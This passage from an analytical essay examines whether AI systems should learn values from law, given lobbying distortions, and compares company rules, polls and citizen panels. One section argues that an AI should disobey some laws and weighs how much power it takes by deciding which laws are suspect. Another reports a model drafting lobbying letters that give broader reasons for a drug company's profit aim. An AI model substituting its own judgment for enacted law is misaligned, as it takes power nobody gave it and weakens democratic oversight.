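| Agency rules | Mixed, because businesses submit most of the comments in many cases | A rule may reflect only the problems that officials heard about |
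| Tariffs, farm payments and occupational licensing | Poor | The AI helps to protect the favoured group |
| Subjects that no law covers | Very poor, because an industry may have blocked a law | Harmful acts may be legal |

Even within one area of law, the quality of the evidence about public values can change. An AI trained on airline law in 1970 might have concluded that Americans wanted to protect airlines from competition. Congress ended that protection in 1978, although most of the industry opposed the change. The 1978 Act is better evidence of what the public valued than the earlier law because it passed despite that opposition.

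The name of an offence is also an unreliable guide. The dairy industry sought a ban on filled milk, and Congress presented it as a measure against fraud.

### Possible repairs

Developers could give less weight to laws that organised groups probably obtained for themselves. Nay calls for research on weighting laws by how well they reflect citizens' views, including those of groups that lawmakers have historically ignored, but doesn't offer a method. Researchers could score each law on who gains, who loses, and whether the losers know about it. They would have to set the scoring rules before looking at particular laws, or they could mark down laws they disliked. They would also need better data, because American lobbying reports don't break spending down by policy.

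Nay also suggests that recent laws may reflect more current public attitudes. On that basis, the 2025 increase in sugar support would count for more than much older bans on fraud. Organised groups would also adapt to any scoring system. For example, the telephone companies that recruited consumer groups to their tax campaign would have scored better for doing so.

Another remedy is to rely on principles that many legal systems share. American sugar growers don't write French or Japanese law, so comparing countries helps remove the effects of one country's lobbies. It does not remove pressures common to many countries, such as those that lead rich countries to subsidise farmers. Widely shared rules can also be cruel. Kazeev and Phan note that parents may legally hit their children in more than 130 jurisdictions.

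Kolt and colleagues suggest human rights as a minimum standard, even where a country's own law violates them. This is a good answer to laws that support slavery or racial persecution, but it would not rule out the import limit, because paying an extra $10 a year does not violate anyone's human rights. The standard would therefore protect people from the gravest abuses of power but leave in place most of the favours that public choice theorists write about.

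### Who gets to choose among laws

An AI that decides which laws deserve to be obeyed takes a power that nobody gave it. Kolt and colleagues warn that such discretion could make the law less certain, undermine its equal application and eventually erode the rule of law. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2025) compares AI models to judges because both must apply general rules to unforeseen cases, and warns that giving anyone such power risks decisions that the public opposes. Judges hold public office and the losing side can often appeal, whereas an AI system may repeat the same mistake in millions of conversations before anybody notices.

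Elhauge's warning about judges applies here too. A reviewer that is usually right can still reject more good laws than bad ones.

However, a system can give a law less weight as evidence of what people want and still obey it. The manufacturer's agent can pay the duty on imported sugar, while the government's adviser declines to treat the quota as proof of what Americans want. Neither cancels a law, but the adviser still has some power, because its view of which laws are suspect could influence many officials. Its developers could publish how much weight it gives different laws, so that growers, food companies and voters can dispute those judgments.

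An AI should disobey some laws. Kolt and colleagues say that a well-designed AI must not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They leave open what it should do about tax laws that exploit a minority too weak to change them. In such cases, an AI assumes less power by declining to help than by working against the law. If it refused to calculate the tax, officials could still collect it and citizens could still challenge it, but if it falsified the records, it would be overruling the legislature.

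### Company rules, polls and public panels

If influence by a small, interested group is enough to disqualify law, it should count against the alternatives too. The most common alternative is a document in which the company that makes the AI describes how it should behave. The company is itself a small, interested group, and it writes the rules without needing to lobby anyone. Kolt and colleagues criticise these documents for lacking public input and scrutiny. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, points out that obeying the law was not among the "hard constraints" in the constitution that Anthropic published for its model Claude in January 2026.

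An AI company's bias varies by subject. It has little reason to favour sugar growers, so its rules on sugar may be fairer than Congress's. But it has a large stake in its own liability, its users' data and competition between AI companies. Customers who dislike its rules can switch to a rival, but people affected by what those customers do with the AI cannot.

Polls are much harder for a small group to control. A researcher could ask a random sample of Americans whether they would pay an extra $10 a year to support sugar growers, and a grower's answer would count no more than anyone else's. Yet whoever pays for the poll chooses the wording, and most people know nothing about the programme until the interviewer describes it. Polls also record mistakes and prejudices. Kazeev and Phan cite an estimate that about 30 per cent of adults worldwide, including majorities in some countries, think physical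 punishment is necessary to bring up a child properly. A poll may therefore be a better guide than law on support for sugar growers, but a worse one on the constitutionally protected rights of an unpopular minority.

Public deliberation gives people time to learn before they answer. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried something close to it for AI when they asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions. A lobby would have trouble influencing 1,000 people who had just been selected. But Anthropic had to combine similar suggestions and rewrite them for training, and it was free to ignore the results. If a panel hears from experts, an industry could also supply many of them.

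No panel could work through the thousands of subjects law covers, and neither polls nor company documents have been tested in as many real disputes as law has. Panels and polls would be most useful where law is weakest as evidence, as in trade protection, or where an industry has kept a subject out of law.

### When AI companies and AI systems shape the law

If AI systems take their values from law, a weak statute benefits AI companies both by reducing what they have to do and by lowering the standard their systems learn. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that technology companies are already well protected because much of what helps them escape accountability is lawful. An AI system that treated whatever is legal as acceptable would approve of those practices.

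The industry's record in 2025 was mixed. Several large AI companies and investors favoured a ten-year ban on states enforcing most AI laws, which the House of Representatives passed in May as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to one. In December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, which gave opponents of those laws part of what Congress had refused them.

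New York's legislature passed Alex Bores's AI safety bill in June 2025, over the objections of technology companies. Before signing it that December, Governor Kathy Hochul obtained changes that cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Opponents of regulation did not defeat the bill, but they won a substantial concession even though the AI industry was divided, as its spending for and against Bores in 2026 showed.

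AI systems can also do some of the lobbying. Nay (2023), in *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*, asked an OpenAI model whether bills in Congress were relevant to particular companies, and it was right in 75.1 per cent of 485 cases. Answering "no" every time would have scored 70.9 per cent, and the previous model scored 52.2 per cent. The newer model also wrote letters to the bills' sponsors. When Nay told it to seek changes that would increase a drug company's profits, but to give broader reasons, it argued that the government should consider research costs when negotiating drug prices. The systems available in 2026 are far more capable.

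Nay worries that automated lobbying could gradually move law away from what citizens want, and so corrupt the record AI is supposed to learn from. Kolt describes the problem as circular, since developers would be trying to control AI agents with laws that AI agents had helped to write. He compares these agents to corporations, which gained legal recognition and then used their power to shape the law in their own favour.

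Cheaper lobbying could also help the public. In the earlier example of the import limit, the public lost because acting on the issue took $15 worth of each household's time. If an AI assistant cut that cost to $1, the public could bid:

$1.2 billion − $120 million = $1.08 billion

The producers could bid only $990 million, so the households would win if they all took part. But many households would still free ride, even on a $1 task, and the producers would use the same technology to write better letters.

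General laws offer some protection from this feedback. Kolt and colleagues note that the California and New York AI laws refer to conduct by an AI that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. AI companies can lobby over the fines and reporting duties in such laws, but would find it much harder to get a legislature to redefine theft for everyone. An AI that learned its basic limits from criminal law would be less exposed to the industry's influence than one that relied mainly on AI statutes.

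Kolt and colleagues also suggest limiting AI's role in lawmaking and leaving important legal decisions to humans. That would help against AI systems that drift from human aims, but not against companies that use AI to lobby human legislators. Nay asks whether lobbying disclosure laws should change to cover AI. Disclosure would at least let legislators know when software had written the letters they receive, though disclosure did not stop industry from dominating the White House's meetings on new rules.
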